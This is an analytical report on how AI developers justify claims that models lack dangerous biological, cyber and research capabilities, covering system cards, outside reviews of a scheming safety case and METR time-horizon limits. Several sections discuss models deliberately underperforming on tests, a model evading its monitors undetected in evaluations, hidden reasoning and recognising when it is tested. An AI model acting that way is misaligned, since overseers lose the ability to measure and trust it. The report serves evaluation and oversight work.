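While the 20 percent limit holds, the bound depends much less on coverage than on the number of independent results. With tripled odds, lowering coverage from 80 to 50 percent raises the bound only from 15 to 17 percent. If the 60 tasks are actually 12 families that succeed or fail together, the bound rises from 15 to 38 percent. The developer should therefore find out whether its tasks cluster before debating coverage at length.

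If the developer would accept any bound under 60 percent, or reject any bound above 1 percent, every cell leads to the same decision, so the guesses don't affect it. But if its limit is 20 percent, five of the 12 cells are acceptable and seven are not. The table is then useful for showing that the decision depends on something nobody knows, but it doesn't help anyone find that out.

The ranges are also guesses. A developer that wants a low answer can leave out the right-hand column as unrealistic, and someone who has never seen a tenfold gain may do so in good faith. Varying one input at a time is also a problem because the inputs may be wrong together. Engineers who misunderstand how attackers work will probably overestimate coverage, set the limit for untested scenarios too low and elicit the model poorly. Changing only coverage to 50 percent, only the limit to 50 percent or only the multiplier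 to ten gives a bound of at most 30 percent, while changing all three gives 42 percent.

The reply is weakest against doubts that the developer left out of the calculation. For example, the table has no row for a model that deliberately fails tests. If the model solved none of the 60 tasks because it was holding back, the starting figure of 4.9 percent is meaningless, and so is every cell derived from it.

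## What developers' reports say about this doubt, and what they leave out

Developers publish most of their absence claims in the system cards that accompany new models. These cards usually contain a description of the tests, some scores and a judgement, but rarely a calculation like the one for the 60 tasks, so readers have to guess how much doubt the developer allowed for.

### The precautionary decisions of 2025

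Until spring 2025, the leading developers generally placed each new model below the level at which they would add stronger safeguards against biological weapons. Anthropic broke the pattern in May, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a set of protections against theft of the model and against its misuse to make weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could give dangerous help. It had clearly ruled this out for earlier models, but Opus 4's knowledge was extensive enough that it could no longer do so. It kept lighter safeguards on the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, which it judged below its thresholds of concern.

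OpenAI did much the same two months later. In its spring report on o3, it had written that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. In July, it released ChatGPT agent, a model from the same family as o3 that could also operate a web browser and run code in a terminal. OpenAI announced in the *ChatGPT agent System Card* that it would "treat this launch as High capability" in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

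These decisions changed how a weak test affects a developer. If a developer adds safeguards only when a test reveals a capability, poor elicitation saves it money. A developer that adds them whenever it can't rule the capability out has a reason to test better, because poor elicitation leaves it with safeguards it may not need. This only works if the developer admits that a test was weak.

The decisions also meant that claims of absence now concern more dangerous capabilities. By November 2026, OpenAI accepted that its new models meet the High threshold in biology, and the remaining question was whether they reach Critical. In the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a model is Critical in biology if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention. Anthropic's second biology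 threshold, CB-2, also concerns new weapons. Claims that a model falls below these thresholds are harder to test than the earlier claims, because evaluators can't build a proxy task around a weapon that nobody has invented.

### The 2025 critique

A critique argued that the reports OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published by mid-2025 mostly didn't support the companies' safety claims. Its main complaint was that the companies gave scores, often high ones, without explaining why those scores meant a model was safe.

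The report on o3 was the clearest case. OpenAI gave results from four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. One was close to saturation, and on the other three the model matched or substantially beat human experts. Those scores can't explain why OpenAI placed o3 below the High threshold. OpenAI didn't argue that written tests overstate practical help, so nobody could assess that as a reason for the classification. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues later gave that view some support.

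Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro "does not yet consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages" of making a weapon. A model that got an attacker past a bottleneck half the time would also fit that description. The company mentioned open-ended red-teaming but reported results only from six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison.

In cybersecurity, OpenAI wrote that its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, though one of them, Deep Research, had solved 70 percent. OpenAI didn't say what percentage would be sufficient. Anthropic reported that Opus 4 had solved the one easy network challenge and one of the three medium ones. If the medium challenges were a random sample, that result would be compatible with a success rate of up to 86 percent on such challenges. For three simulated networks,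 Anthropic said only that Opus 4 generally did better than Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had passed two of them.

The critique also collected cases in which a different way of running or scoring a test gave a much higher result.

| Developer | Test | Score first reported | Later or competing score | What differed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks | 0.21 | 0.51 | METR did the elicitation |
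| Google DeepMind | Its only test of AI research ability | About 0.15 | About 0.72 | The model got several attempts |
| Meta | One set of cyber tests | 5% | 100% | Other researchers did the elicitation |

The Anthropic row refers to Claude Sonnet 3.6. Anthropic scored the next model, Sonnet 3.7, at 0.24, an apparent improvement of 0.03. The difference between two teams' scores for the same model was ten times as large.

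The critique accepted that Google DeepMind's cyber scores were low enough to suggest that the capability was absent, and that the model Meta tested didn't really have dangerous cyber abilities. Meta's conclusion was true, but its test couldn't support it and would probably have led to the same conclusion about a more dangerous model.

The examples were also hand-picked, because the companies published too little for a systematic comparison. We can't tell from these examples how large the typical error was.

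### What the newest reports claim

The table compares two reports from November 2026 with two from 2025. One of the 2025 reports covers gpt-oss, an open-weight model. The last column shows what each developer disclosed about the result that would have changed its mind.

| Model | Absence claim | Some of the tests and elicitation | A doubt that remains | What would have changed the claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
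| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI, 2026) | High but not Critical in biology | A simulated laboratory project; two experts prompting a version without safeguards | The experts used minimal prompts | No threshold yet for the laboratory project |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic, 2026) | Below CB-2 in biology | Teams wrote plans with the model's help, and graders scored them | The teams had trouble with the tools | No clear cut-off score |
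| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI, 2025) | Below High in biology and cybersecurity | OpenAI fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as possible | Simple scaffolds and limited training data | A judgement by OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google DeepMind, 2025) | No dangerous capability with biological and similar weapons | Red-teaming; six multiple-choice tests | No comparison with people | Not stated |

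OpenAI now makes it easier to see which tests its conclusions depend on. In 2025, readers often had to guess which of a dozen scores mattered. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate headings for biological evaluations used to assess High capability, those used to assess Critical capability, and those included only for information. It does much the same for cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

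The document covers two models, Astra and the cheaper Sol. According to passages quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), both are Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology, but only Astra is High in AI self-improvement. OpenAI said in July that none of its GPT-5.6 models reached that level, and Astra is the first model it has released to the public that does.

*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reproduces OpenAI's descriptions of several imaginative new biology tests. In one, run by the company Sequitur Research, Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory and design two rounds of checks on the results. The work would take weeks in a real laboratory. The model had to plan the experiment, operate instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret data, with no human help once the run had started.

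This tests something close to the second half of the Critical definition, the ability to do the whole job alone. The simulation assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility, which is sensible when the claim is that a model lacks a capability. But OpenAI writes that it doesn't yet have "an indicative threshold" for how much success would be worrying. The test can therefore inform a judgement about Astra, but no score on it would automatically have changed the conclusion. OpenAI does call the test exploratory, and disclosing that there is no threshold is more useful than reporting that the model fell below an undefined one.

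Another test, EUREKA-Bench, deals with scenarios that nobody has listed. The model has to invent methods for prediction problems in computational biology, such as predicting enzyme function or protein stability, and OpenAI grades each method's accuracy separately from its novelty. The reasoning is that scientific creativity could open up threat-relevant research that is hard to anticipate, so OpenAI measures this general ability, which many new threats would need, instead of trying to list every threat. A low score would count against a wide range of unlisted threats, but not against those that don't need the model's creativity, such as an attacker using an idea from a published paper.

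In a third test, Bio-Probe, the model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the model can't have seen the answers in training. Relying on unpublished results keeps the test very small. If a model got about half of 21 yes-or-no questions right, the usual 95 percent error bar would be about 21 percentage points either way, and wider if results from the same academic are correlated.

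### Two experts and a minimal prompt

For Astra, OpenAI also invited two leading experts in pandemic science to see whether a version without safeguards would reveal sensitive, non-public information about biological threats. They were told to use minimal, open-ended prompts, like an adversary without specialised knowledge looking for dangerous ideas. Turner quotes their verdict that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel threats.

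This is good evidence about what a naive user could get from the model, but the first half of the 2025 definition of Critical is about helping an *expert*. An expert would write better prompts, notice a promising fragment in a poor answer and ask about it again. The two pandemic scientists could have played that part, but their instructions were to play someone less capable. Their result therefore leaves open how much a specialist could get from several weeks with the same model.

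Two experts is also a very small sample. If each counts as one independent attempt to get something dangerous out of the model, and both failed, then by the formula for zero successes, up to 78 percent of such experts might still succeed. That figure isn't an estimate of the risk, and the experts surely learned more than a pass or a fail would convey. But what they learned is in their internal report, which the public can't read.

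OpenAI calls this exercise a pilot. The exercise would be more informative if the same experts repeated it with unrestricted prompting, because the difference between the two results would measure the elicitation gap for that task.

### Anthropic's 3 out of 10

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) says they are the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. A claim that the underlying model lacks a capability therefore matters most for Mythos, whose users face fewer safeguards.

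To assess the model against CB-2, Anthropic had teams work on research scenarios with its help and asked graders to score their reports. One scenario concerned bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria but not people. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results. The graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario thought they couldn't have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. But no report so far has scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

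These numbers are better than anything available to the 2025 critique because they measure help to people in meaningful units. They also support different conclusions. At eight hours a day, 15 working days is 120 hours, 7.5 times the 16 hours that participants were asked about. The model apparently saved a lot of labour, but the resulting plans were still not very feasible. Anthropic's conclusion depends on giving more weight to feasibility than to labour saved, which is reasonable if a bad plan is useless, but less so if an expert could repair it in a few weeks.

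Mowshowitz agrees that the model is below CB-2, but asks what feasibility score would have crossed that threshold. The model's score of 3 out of 10 would be fairly close to a cut-off of 5 but comfortably below a cut-off of 9. Without a cut-off, readers can conclude from the score only that the plans were poor, and a future developer under commercial pressure could claim that almost any score was low enough to fall below the threshold.

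The small sample also adds uncertainty. Even if all 16 people in the bacteriophage scenario had worked alone and none had produced a feasible plan, up to 17 percent of similar people might still be able to produce one. Because they worked in teams, there were fewer independent results, so the upper bound is higher.

The teams also reported "significant operational issues" with particular products and tools, which don't necessarily reflect the model's ability. To its credit, Anthropic found and disclosed this elicitation gap. A determined attacker would fix those faults, so an outsider would need to know how much they lowered the scores. Anthropic could repair the tools and repeat the exercise with a few of the same teams. If feasibility stayed at 3, the faults would matter much less to the argument.

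Other weaknesses came more clearly from the model itself. It cited literature that was only superficially relevant, and it overestimated the novelty of its small variations on existing work. An expert team could catch some of these errors, which novices would probably miss. So the best team's score is more relevant to CB-2 than the average across teams, and the top-rated report did come from a team of phage experts.

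Anthropic also decided that the model does not trigger "Autonomy Threat Model 2", which concerns AI that greatly speeds up research and development. This absence claim is more disputed than the first. Mowshowitz objects to it, citing a METR estimate that AI is already speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly 3. If the threshold were a doubling, for example, the central estimate would fall just below it and the upper end well above. A developer going by the central estimate would report that the model had not reached the threshold, even though the upper end of the range would prevent it from ruling the capability out.

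### Four ways of expressing doubt

Many reports express doubt only in a general caveat. In September, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the previous versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, fell short of CB-2, and it kept the same biological safeguards. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a more specific caveat that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings". Both statements are true and worth making, but they would apply equally to a test of ten tasks or ten thousand, so readers can't use them to work out how much to adjust a result.

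A numerical margin is more demanding, because critics can dispute its size and experience can show that it was too small. Anthropic's 2023 scaling policy set a "safety buffer" of six times the effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms, so that a test would trigger a warning well before training reached the dangerous level. A margin measured in compute is better suited to judging how soon the next model might be dangerous than how much an attacker could gain from the present model with a better scaffold.

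Google DeepMind uses an early-warning threshold. In 2025, it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached this "alert threshold" for cyber uplift but not the critical level. Such a threshold needs to be low enough to allow for better elicitation. Suppose a developer considers a 50 percent success rate dangerous and thinks that better elicitation could triple the odds of success. It should then set the threshold at a measured success rate of 25 percent, since tripling odds of one to three makes them even. If the odds could rise tenfold, it should set the threshold at 9 percent. Outsiders can't check whether the threshold is low enough if the developer doesn't publish it.

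In August 2026, OpenAI said of Astra, "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". Of the four statements, only this one makes the doubt a direct reason to act. OpenAI put extra security on copies of the model, including encryption and tighter access controls, began monitoring all of the model's tool use, and paused internal work that didn't yet comply. When OpenAI concluded in September that Astra was Critical, many of the safeguards were already in place.

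But a developer can also use "cannot rule out" to avoid saying how likely a capability is. The phrase covers both a model that almost certainly has the capability and one with a 2 percent chance of having it, and a developer that has already added the safeguards has little reason to find out which it has. The difference matters to people outside the company who have to prepare, such as a bank deciding how urgently to patch its software.

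### What the error bars cover

When developers do publish error bars, these usually cover only sampling error. OpenAI's September report on GPT-6 Astra gives 95 percent intervals in a table of results for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. The intervals show how precisely OpenAI measured the refusal rate for a fixed set of attacks, so they don't account for new methods an attacker might use.

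OpenAI partly addressed this by taking half of the attacks in each test from an automated attacker it had not used to train the model. If the model had only learned to recognise familiar attacks, it would do worse on that half. A developer testing for dangerous capabilities could similarly ask a separate team to write half of its cyber tasks from the threat scenarios alone, then check whether a stronger model's success rate differs between the two halves. A large difference would show that the result depends heavily on who writes the tasks.

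In the same report, OpenAI measures multi-turn jailbreaks in a way that suits absence claims even better, plotting the model's success against the attacker's budget. With a budget of ten attempts, the model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Counting repeated attempts matters a great deal when failures are rare. On a different test, in which outside material contained hidden malicious instructions, robustness rose from 96.23 to 99.79 percent. If each attempt had the same chance of success, independent of the others, an attacker with 100 tries would have got through at least once 98 percent of the time before the improvement and 19 percent after it. That is a large improvement, but a score of 99.79 percent can still leave a substantial chance of failure over many attempts.

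It is odd for a developer to count an attacker's repeated attempts when measuring safeguards but not capabilities, because an attacker who can retry a jailbreak can generally retry an exploit too. Reporting capability against the number of attempts would also have settled the 2025 dispute over Google DeepMind's figures of 0.15 and 0.72, because both would have been points on the same curve.

None of these intervals accounts for a model that deliberately underperforms. OpenAI reports that when it pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could do this in evaluations without being detected. GPT-6.2 Astra then showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. Mowshowitz notes that its scores on the High-level biology tests fell slightly from its predecessor's, and worries about sandbagging. The fall could equally be noise or a side effect of training for other things, but developers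 can no longer safely assume that a lower score means a less capable model.

OpenAI looked for signs that GPT-6 Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text and found none. From this it inferred that the risk of the model evading its monitors "may largely be bounded to lower reasoning tasks". But a search could easily miss hidden reasoning, which is meant to look like ordinary text. The strength of the inference therefore depends on the method's sensitivity, which would be the most useful figure to have.

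### Arguing from an earlier model

Developers often support a claim that a new model lacks a dangerous capability by comparing it with an older model. Anthropic's June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 5 states that the model "does not advance our capability frontier". Its July 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 describes that model as "not more capable overall" than Claude Fable 5, which was already on general release.

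The 2025 critique objected to a similar-sounding argument. Anthropic had repeatedly noted that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4. But Anthropic couldn't rule out dangerous capabilities in Opus 4, so a model could be less capable than Opus 4 and still be dangerous. The July 2026 argument is stronger because its reference point is Fable 5, which Anthropic had already judged fit for general release. If Fable 5 was acceptable and Opus 5 can do no more, then Opus 5 should be acceptable with the same safeguards.

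Comparing Opus 5 with Fable 5 can still mislead in two ways. If Anthropic underestimated Fable 5, it will have underestimated Opus 5 as well, because the comparison carries over any errors in the earlier assessment. And a model that is no more capable *overall* may still be more capable in the dangerous area being assessed. In Anthropic's September results, Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on "almost all" of the cyber evaluations in the report, so even a much stronger model didn't have a clear lead on every one.

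Small improvements between releases can also add up. Mowshowitz describes the biology results for Mythos 5.2 as a modest improvement and compares the situation to a slowly boiling frog. Suppose each release multiplies the odds of success at a dangerous task by 1.5, and each time the developer decides the new model is close enough to its predecessor. After six releases, the odds are about 11 times higher, and a success rate of 1 percent has become 10 percent. A developer can avoid this by comparing every new model with the same fixed reference as well as with the previous one.

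### How far the new reports answer the critique

The critics' main request, which would take little effort to meet, was that companies report their results, explain how they interpret them, and say what would change their minds. STREAM, a reporting standard that researchers published in August 2025 for chemical and biological evaluations, turns this into a checklist. Developers should explain how each test relates to a threat and what results would rule the capability in or out. They should describe how they built and scored the test, which version of the model they used, and how they elicited its capabilities. They should report the uncertainty in the scores and compare them with a human baseline. For the overall conclusion, they should state what evidence would have falsified it and how long staff had to interpret the results before release.

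On the first parts of this list, the November 2026 reports are clearly better than those of 2025. OpenAI separates the tests that bear on a threshold from the rest, and describes the version of the model its experts used. Anthropic reports how long the same work would take without the model and admits that its tools were a hindrance. OpenAI also admits that one threshold is missing, which is some progress, because in 2025 Anthropic referred to "thresholds" for many of its tests, mostly without saying what they meant.

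The reports are still weakest at specifying what result would disprove the claim that a model lacks a capability. OpenAI's simulated laboratory project has no threshold, and Anthropic's feasibility score has no evident cut-off. Mowshowitz thinks that assessments under Anthropic's policy remain "a function of vibes", in which staff collect a lot of data and then make a decision, usually a good one. Setting a threshold in advance would still require judgement, but developers would exercise it before anyone knew whether the result would delay a release.

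There is a reasonable case against fixed cut-offs. A single score may be a bad summary of many weak pieces of evidence, and a developer that has committed itself to a cut-off of "5 out of 10" may find that a model with a score of 4 alarms every expert who uses it. To avoid this problem, the developer can set a score at which it may not claim the capability is absent, but remain free to withhold the claim at lower scores for other reasons. The cut-off would then restrict only claims of absence, which the developer has an incentive to make even when they are unjustified.

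STREAM measures disclosure, so a developer could satisfy it while running a poor test. A report might state that two experts used minimal prompts and that finding something dangerous would have changed the conclusion. This disclosure would still help, because outsiders could see how little the test covered and raise the bound on what the model might be able to do. A developer can go further and set out its whole argument for review, as Google DeepMind did in its safety case on scheming.

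### Why the reports are brief

OpenAI says it withheld what its two experts found because publishing it could draw attention to harmful biological ideas, which is a good reason. The same applies to details of a working exploit. Published test questions could also end up in later models' training data.

These reasons don't justify everything that developers sometimes leave out. Nobody could build a weapon from knowing how many hours the experts spent, how many prompts they wrote or what sort of finding would have changed the verdict. A developer could also give the hazardous findings to a government institute and publish only whether the institute agreed with the developer's conclusion.

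Time is the other constraint. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio received access to the model on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November, partly because SecureBio had found a version that rarely refused requests on its test of evading biosecurity screening. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. Two and a half weeks is long enough to run benchmarks, but too short to recruit people for an eight-week laboratory trial like that of Hong and colleagues, or to find out what a skilled team could do with a month of practice.

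Haste produces errors as well as gaps. Nineteen days after publishing its report on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a medical test, because it had set up the evaluation incorrectly. A similar mistake in a dangerous-capability test could make a model look safer than it is until someone noticed. OpenAI lists such corrections in a public change log, which is good practice, but people are already using the model by the time the corrections appear.

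A developer could write down before testing begins which result would change its conclusion, so neither information hazards nor time pressure explains why a report would leave this out. A less charitable explanation is that naming the result would limit what the developer could decide later. Length needn't be an obstacle either, judging by SecureBio, which published a short summary for general readers and put its full results, methods and limitations in a separate technical report.

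## What outside reviewers and evaluators concluded about absence claims

Most developers publish too little of their reasoning for outsiders to check it. The safety case that Google DeepMind published in 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro is an exception. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In this one, Google DeepMind argues that the model can't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developer didn't intend.

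DeepMind first claims that, to do severe harm, a scheming model would need both stealth on a par with the most skilled humans and situational awareness, which is roughly an understanding of what it is and what situation it is in. DeepMind then uses proxy tasks to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

### Six reviewers and three months

In April 2026, six outside reviewers published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They came from Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London. Each worked on the review about one day a week for three months, or about four person-months in total. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

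The reviewers first read the safety case separately, to avoid groupthink. Then they checked its logic, worked out how the model could cause harm, weighed the evidence and wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments against parts of the original. They set out to show that the model was not safe to deploy, because people who write a safety case tend to look for evidence that supports it. One of the six reviewers, Robin Bloomfield, helped create the Assurance 2.0 method they used, so their favourable verdict on the method isn't entirely independent.

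Some of the reviewers' strongest objections were unrelated to the tests. They doubted that severe harm requires exceptional stealth, and gave two counterexamples in which one bad change got past ordinary controls. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after faulty code sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes.

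These examples aren't perfect. Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for a severe loss. Both cases were accidents, while a saboteur would have to make a harmful change look innocent. But getting one bad change past a reviewer probably takes much less skill than DeepMind assumes is needed. If that assumption is wrong, a model could fail every stealth test and still be dangerous.

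### How the reviewers graded the tests

Two of the reviewers weighed the test results. For each claim, they considered whether the results were more to be expected if the claim was true than if it was false. They examined three things:

- proxy validity, or whether the tasks were a reasonable stand-in for the ability
- performance, or whether the results robustly showed that the model did badly on those tasks
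- transfer, or how far the results supported a claim about the model in deployment

They graded the support for each claim as strong, moderate, weak, or mixed/neutral, with a fifth grade for evidence against the claim. The stealth results gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support to the broader claim that it lacks the stealth that would matter in deployment. The grades for situational awareness were also moderate for the behaviours DeepMind tested and weak for the ability in deployment. A decision to deploy depends on the broader claim, for which the evidence was weaker.

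One of the counter-cases explains much of the gap. DeepMind had not shown that the model wasn't sandbagging. DeepMind's situational-awareness tests covered a narrow range, and its stealth tests overlapped more than one would expect from their number. The model might also have tools or accumulated context in deployment that it lacked in the tests. Sandbagging is especially hard to rule out here, because a model with good situational awareness would be better at recognising a test and deliberately underperforming.

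A grade of "weak" means that the tests shouldn't change anyone's mind much, not that the model probably has the ability. A reader who already had good reasons to think Gemini 2.5 Pro was bad at scheming could accept all the grades and still agree with DeepMind.

### Why they gave no numbers

The reviewers decided not to express each grade as a likelihood ratio, the factor by which the results should change the odds that the claim is true. One reason was that the probabilities would have been highly subjective. Another was that the pieces of evidence overlapped. Five tests with a ratio of 2 each have a combined ratio of 32 if they are independent but only 2 if they all repeat the same information, and the reviewers would have had to guess where the combined ratio fell between those two figures.

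The reviewers disagreed with DeepMind mainly about whether the tasks measured the right abilities and whether the results would carry over to deployment. More careful arithmetic wouldn't have settled either question. The two reviewers who weighed the evidence valued having to look at it from several angles, but they found the outputs "not directly useful" and recommend the exercise only if there is time. The team didn't estimate confidence in the whole case because it thought the argument had logical gaps that DeepMind should fix first.

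These are good reasons not to publish a single number, but readers still have to guess what "weak" means. A range would have been a reasonable compromise, still vague but clearer than the word alone. If "weak" meant a likelihood ratio between 1 and 3, for example, someone who initially saw a 20 percent chance that the model had the ability would end up between 20 and 8 percent.

### The case for DeepMind's approach

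DeepMind itself listed "defeaters", doubts that could overturn its safety case, including some about whether human oversight would work as assumed. It called them important but expected the safety case to hold in the near future. The reviewers objected that DeepMind neither estimated the risk from these doubts nor explained why that risk was acceptable.

Even so, a big advantage of arguing from inability is that DeepMind didn't have to prove the model's goals were good, which nobody knows how to do reliably. The reviewers also praised the clear structure, the thoughtful tests and the decision to publish those tests. They considered the case unusually explicit compared with most public justifications for deploying a leading model. They could criticise it in such detail only because DeepMind had published it.

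The conclusion also has some protection against error because it holds if the model lacks *either* ability. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the model has sufficient stealth and a 20 percent chance that it has sufficient situational awareness. If these chances are independent, the probability that it has both is only 4 percent. But if one problem, such as sandbagging, could have spoiled both sets of tests, the probability could be as high as 20 percent.

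The reviewers may have applied too strict a standard. They couldn't tell whether DeepMind used the safety case to decide on deployment or wrote it as exploratory research, and they judged it as if a deployment decision depended on it. A research paper doesn't need a full hazard analysis or a description of which of Google's roughly 185,000 employees would use the model. The reviewers agree that the gaps reflect the state of the field and not just DeepMind's work. But the inference from the test tasks to deployment would be just as weak in a research paper.

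Better tests might not have satisfied the reviewers either. They argue that behavioural tests alone can't support a decision with such high stakes when nobody understands the system's inner workings. In aviation and nuclear power, safety also depends on evidence about how an organisation designs, checks and runs its systems. The reviewers add that some of the abilities behind stealth and situational awareness make a model more useful, so developers are trying to create those abilities.

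### Using task length as an upper limit

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR notes that models are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours.

An upper limit on a model's horizon can support an absence claim. If an attack would take an expert 15 hours, and evaluators show that the model's horizon on this kind of work is below 12 hours, they can argue that the model, working alone, would fail at the attack more often than not.

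METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains the calculation. METR has about 230 tasks in about 80 families, and knows or estimates how long each would take a person. It runs the model several times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the model's horizon, and β describes how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half. Failures on long tasks lower the estimate of h. For example, if a model failed every task longer than eight hours, a horizon of 20 hours would fit the results badly.

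To get a 95 percent interval, METR repeatedly resamples the task families, the tasks within them and the attempts at each task, refits the curve each time, and leaves out the highest and lowest 2.5 percent of the results. Like other error bars, the interval covers only random variation from sampling.

A model can also sometimes complete tasks longer than its horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, and it succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks of a little over an hour, about a tenth as long. Because the curve is symmetric, the formula also predicts 20 percent success on tasks ten times as long as the horizon, or about 120 hours. METR had no tasks that long, so this prediction may be badly wrong. Still, a 20 percent chance might be enough for an attacker who can retry.

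### When few unsolved tasks remain

Most tasks behind METR's original time horizons took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report*. As models improved, the suite ran out of tasks they would fail. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number estimated to take at least eight hours from 14 to 31.

The table shows the effect on two models.

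| Model | Horizon, old suite | Upper limit, old suite | Horizon, new suite | Upper limit, new suite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 hours | 21 hours | 5.3 hours | 12 hours |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 hours | 4.7 hours | 3.6 hours | 8 hours |

For Opus 4.5, the new tasks lowered the upper limit from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times, while the estimate itself barely changed. An evaluator could now argue that the model would usually fail at the 15-hour attack. The old upper limit of 21 hours was too high to support that argument. For GPT-5, the upper limit rose because the model did better on the new suite than the old results had suggested. A limit calculated from one set of tasks may therefore not hold for another, even when both sets come from the same evaluators.

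Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives the interval as 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The upper limit was again more than five times the estimate, and an evaluator could no longer rule out the 15-hour attack, or even one that would take an expert a full working week.

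METR had few failures by Opus 4.6 to learn from. Cotra reports that the suite had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, and that the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time and never solved the other five. No task in the suite was longer than 30 hours, so the 66-hour limit comes from the assumed shape of the curve rather than from observed failures on tasks of that length.

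METR's resampling method explains why a handful of failures gives such a loose upper limit. Suppose all the tasks that a model always fails come from three of the 80 families. For each resample, METR draws 80 families at random, with repeats allowed, so about 5 percent of the resamples will contain none of those three. The fitted horizon in these resamples can be enormous, and then the upper limit will be too, because it cuts off only the top 2.5 percent of results.

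### How far to trust the hours

Even the long tasks that remained were a weak basis for a limit. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. It found that 80 percent of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates in a noisy set are likely to be too high, so METR suspects that the horizons of the best models are too high as well. Correcting for this might lower them by about 30 percent, but METR couldn't rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60 percent.

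Other corrections go the opposite way. ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. Including people's failed attempts as well as their successful ones raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but their growth rate changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

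Better performance on easy tasks can also lower a model's fitted time horizon. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The model's occasional failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, which pushed the halfway point further out.

A different assumption matters more for limits beyond the longest task. METR's formula treats every tenfold increase in task length as an equal step in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked this with 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, though the assumption held fairly well outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If difficulty also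 levels off somewhere above 30 hours, a model could advance through that range quickly, and nobody could see this from shorter tasks.

The horizon may also be less informative about very long projects. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task. Cotra points out that people usually divide work lasting months into smaller pieces, and that teams of AI agents might do the same. An attacker who could split a long operation into one-day jobs might only need a model with a one-day horizon. Cotra doubts this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project that cleanly might itself take two months. But an upper limit on the horizon can't rule out a long attack unless the evaluator has considered whether the attack can be divided.

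### METR's November 2026 report

METR has since built harder tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. That is well above the 16 hours at which METR had called measurements with its previous suite unreliable.

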